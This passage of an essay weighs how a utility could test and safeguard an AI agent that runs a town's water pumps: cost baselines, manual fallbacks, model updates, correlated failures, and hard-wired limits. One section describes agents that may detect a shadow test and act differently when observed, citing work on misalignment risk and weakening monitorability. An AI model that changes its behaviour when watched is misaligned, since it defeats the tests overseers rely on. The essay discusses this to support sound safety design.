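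Once the agent controls the pumps, the utility can alternate weekly between it and the old controls, and compare costs, low-pressure incidents and motor starts. Here too the result depends on the baseline. Suppose electricity costs half as much between 11 pm and 7 am, when the town uses 2,400 of its 12,000 cubic metres a day. The old controls start a pump whenever the tank drops a little, so pumping follows demand. If pumping a cubic metre costs one unit at the daytime rate, pumping for the full 24 hours costs 10,800 units.

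The agent learns to let the tank fall to 2,000 cubic metres by 11 pm and to fill it to 4,750, the highest level the utility allows, by 7 am. It now pumps 5,150 cubic metres at half price, which cuts the day's cost by 13%, to 9,425 units. A cheap timer could save just as much, and with these prices and limits no controller could save more, because the tank has no room for more cheap water. A utility that compared the agent only with its old controls would miss this and credit the saving to the agent.

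The agent could beat the timer only where conditions vary, for example when prices change every hour, a pump loses efficiency or a main bursts. Running the agent and the timer in alternating weeks can measure the difference in the first two cases. Bursts are too rare for a few months of testing to show much, so the utility would have to replay past bursts in a simulator, which may be inaccurate.

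### A fallback that people can still run

The town's timer and float switch do the job of a signal's stored plans, but they only cover ordinary days. On a bad day, someone has to run the pumps by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, or miss a problem because the AI missed it.

The weeks without the agent can solve part of this problem. They keep the timer in use, so faults in it show up during routine operation, and they give the operators regular practice. This is a good reason to keep alternating after the evaluation ends, perhaps by running without the agent one week in eight, though the utility would lose some of the agent's savings in those weeks.

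As a simpler safeguard, a person could approve every decision, since the agent makes only 48 a day, far fewer than a signal does. But that is more than 17,000 a year, nearly all of them sensible, and an operator who has approved thousands of good proposals will probably stop reading them. It seems better to ask for approval only when a proposal is unusual or hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

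Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that people will have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI displaces workers. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

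Tennessee could test each new version of its software for a month because the state and its researchers decided when to change it. A pump may last 15 years or more, but the company that supplies an AI agent may replace the agent's model within months, and the utility may have no say.

Suppose approval takes one month of shadow testing and two months of trials in alternating weeks. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version spends half that time being tested. If the supplier replaces it every three months, each version is replaced as soon as it is approved.

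A utility can ask for a contract that lets it keep an approved version for a fixed time and return to it if a new one causes problems. The agencies recommend this kind of rollback, and they also want cryptographic proof that an agent is running the expected code. The utility could instead run a model on its own computers, where no supplier can change it remotely. But an old model keeps its known weaknesses and may be vulnerable to new forms of prompt injection, so freezing it is a weaker guarantee for an agent than for a signal policy.

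Each approval of an agent also needs more tests than approval of a signal policy would. One run of each test situation is enough for a frozen policy, but an agent may respond differently to an identical prompt, so the utility would have to run each important situation many times. By the same calculation as for the clean test year, 300 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

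### One flaw in many towns

Suppose 50 utilities use agents built on the same model, and each agent fails badly on one day a year. If the failures are independent, a town in trouble can usually borrow crews and water tankers from its neighbours. If they all come from one flaw, such as mishandling a change to a shared weather feed, all 50 towns may lose control of their pumps on the same morning. Each town still averages one bad day a year, so no utility could tell from its own records which kind of failure it faces.

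Signals can also share a policy, as the gantries on Interstate 24 do, but a bad policy there affects one road. A few companies supply general AI models to customers in every industry. Pendleton and colleagues emphasise this concentration, and add that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, which need power and water. In the worst case, the agent that runs a town's pumps may depend on a data centre that needs the town's water.

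Utilities could agree to adopt a new model in stages, so that a few towns find any flaw before the rest start using the model. The mask and the fallback should also come from a different supplier and contain no AI model, because a safeguard built on the same model could fail at the same time.

### When the agent can recognise a test

A signal policy receives numbers such as queue lengths, and nothing in its training would reward it for behaving better when engineers are watching. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that language-model agents, by contrast, may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that existing evaluation methods are immature. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

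During the shadow test of the pumps, the agent could work out that its decisions aren't being carried out. If it asks for a third pump and the flow meter doesn't change, its record of past decisions won't match the data. The utility could hide the mismatch by giving the agent simulated readings, but then it would no longer be testing on live data. It could instead erase the agent's memory after every decision, but an agent that keeps its memory in service might behave differently.

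Such a test still shows that the agent can do the job, since it could hardly produce good schedules for months by accident. It gives weaker evidence that the agent will behave the same way in service. Alternating weeks help, because the agent controls real pumps and has fewer signs that it is being tested. Unannounced checks throughout the agent's service also help. None of these measures gives as much assurance as a limit that works however the agent behaves.

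AI companies have the same difficulty with their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models' pursuit of aims that nobody intended, as low. It listed as a limitation that the models might be aware of being tested more often than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

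The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Because the review concerns catastrophic harm, it provides little evidence about how likely an agent is to mismanage a town's pumps.

An operator who relies on a model being unable to do something has that assurance only until a more capable model arrives, and the limit can be hard to find. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results, although it thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. The guards on Interstate 24 would work equally well on a far more capable policy, and a utility should want a float switch that works however capable its controller is.

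### The case for moving faster

Waiting also does harm. Every month the learned policy on Interstate 24 spent in shadow mode, drivers got worse warnings than it could have given them. A utility with leaking pipes and too few engineers loses water and delays repairs every day it waits. Some utilities will also wait for bad reasons, as signal departments probably do, because nobody gets blamed for keeping an old signal timer.

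Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now because they expect changes to become difficult and very expensive once AI is built into infrastructure. For the town, this means installing the hard-wired limits and the narrow interface early. Both are useful with any controller, including the present one, and having them in place would shorten the wait for an agent.

Agents also have an advantage over earlier optimisers because they can give reasons in words. SCOOT could show an engineer its predicted queues, and a trained signal policy can show little more than the scores of its options. An agent could recommend running two pumps at 5:30 pm because the evening peak will take 200 cubic metres more than the pumps can supply, and the tank must hold 2,200 cubic metres by 6 pm. An operator can check each of those figures in a minute and catch a mistake that the command alone would not reveal.

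However, the model also generates the explanation, which may not give the real cause of the decision. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. Operators should therefore treat the explanation as a set of claims to check. The explanation is most useful where a person makes the decision, as with Google's Green Light, and least useful where the agent acts alone at night.

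The town's agent would need little new trust if, like Shanghai's model at Wujiaochang, it did the analysis and left the control to conventional equipment. It could study a month of data and write a better timetable for the pumps, which an engineer would check and the existing timer would run. The utility would get most of the savings on ordinary days without connecting the agent to the pumps. But it would lose the agent's quick response to a burst main, which may be the best reason to want an agent.

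That requires giving the agent some direct control, which the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks seems to rule out. But the risk of choosing a number from zero to three depends mostly on the limits around the choice. The utility can measure that risk without an agent by connecting the mask, the float switch and the pressure rules to a simulated network and having a simple program choose the most harmful permitted option every half hour for a year. If the simulated town never runs short of clean water, the task is low-risk to the extent that the simulation is accurate. If the town does run short, the utility has found a gap in its limits that would be dangerous with any controller.
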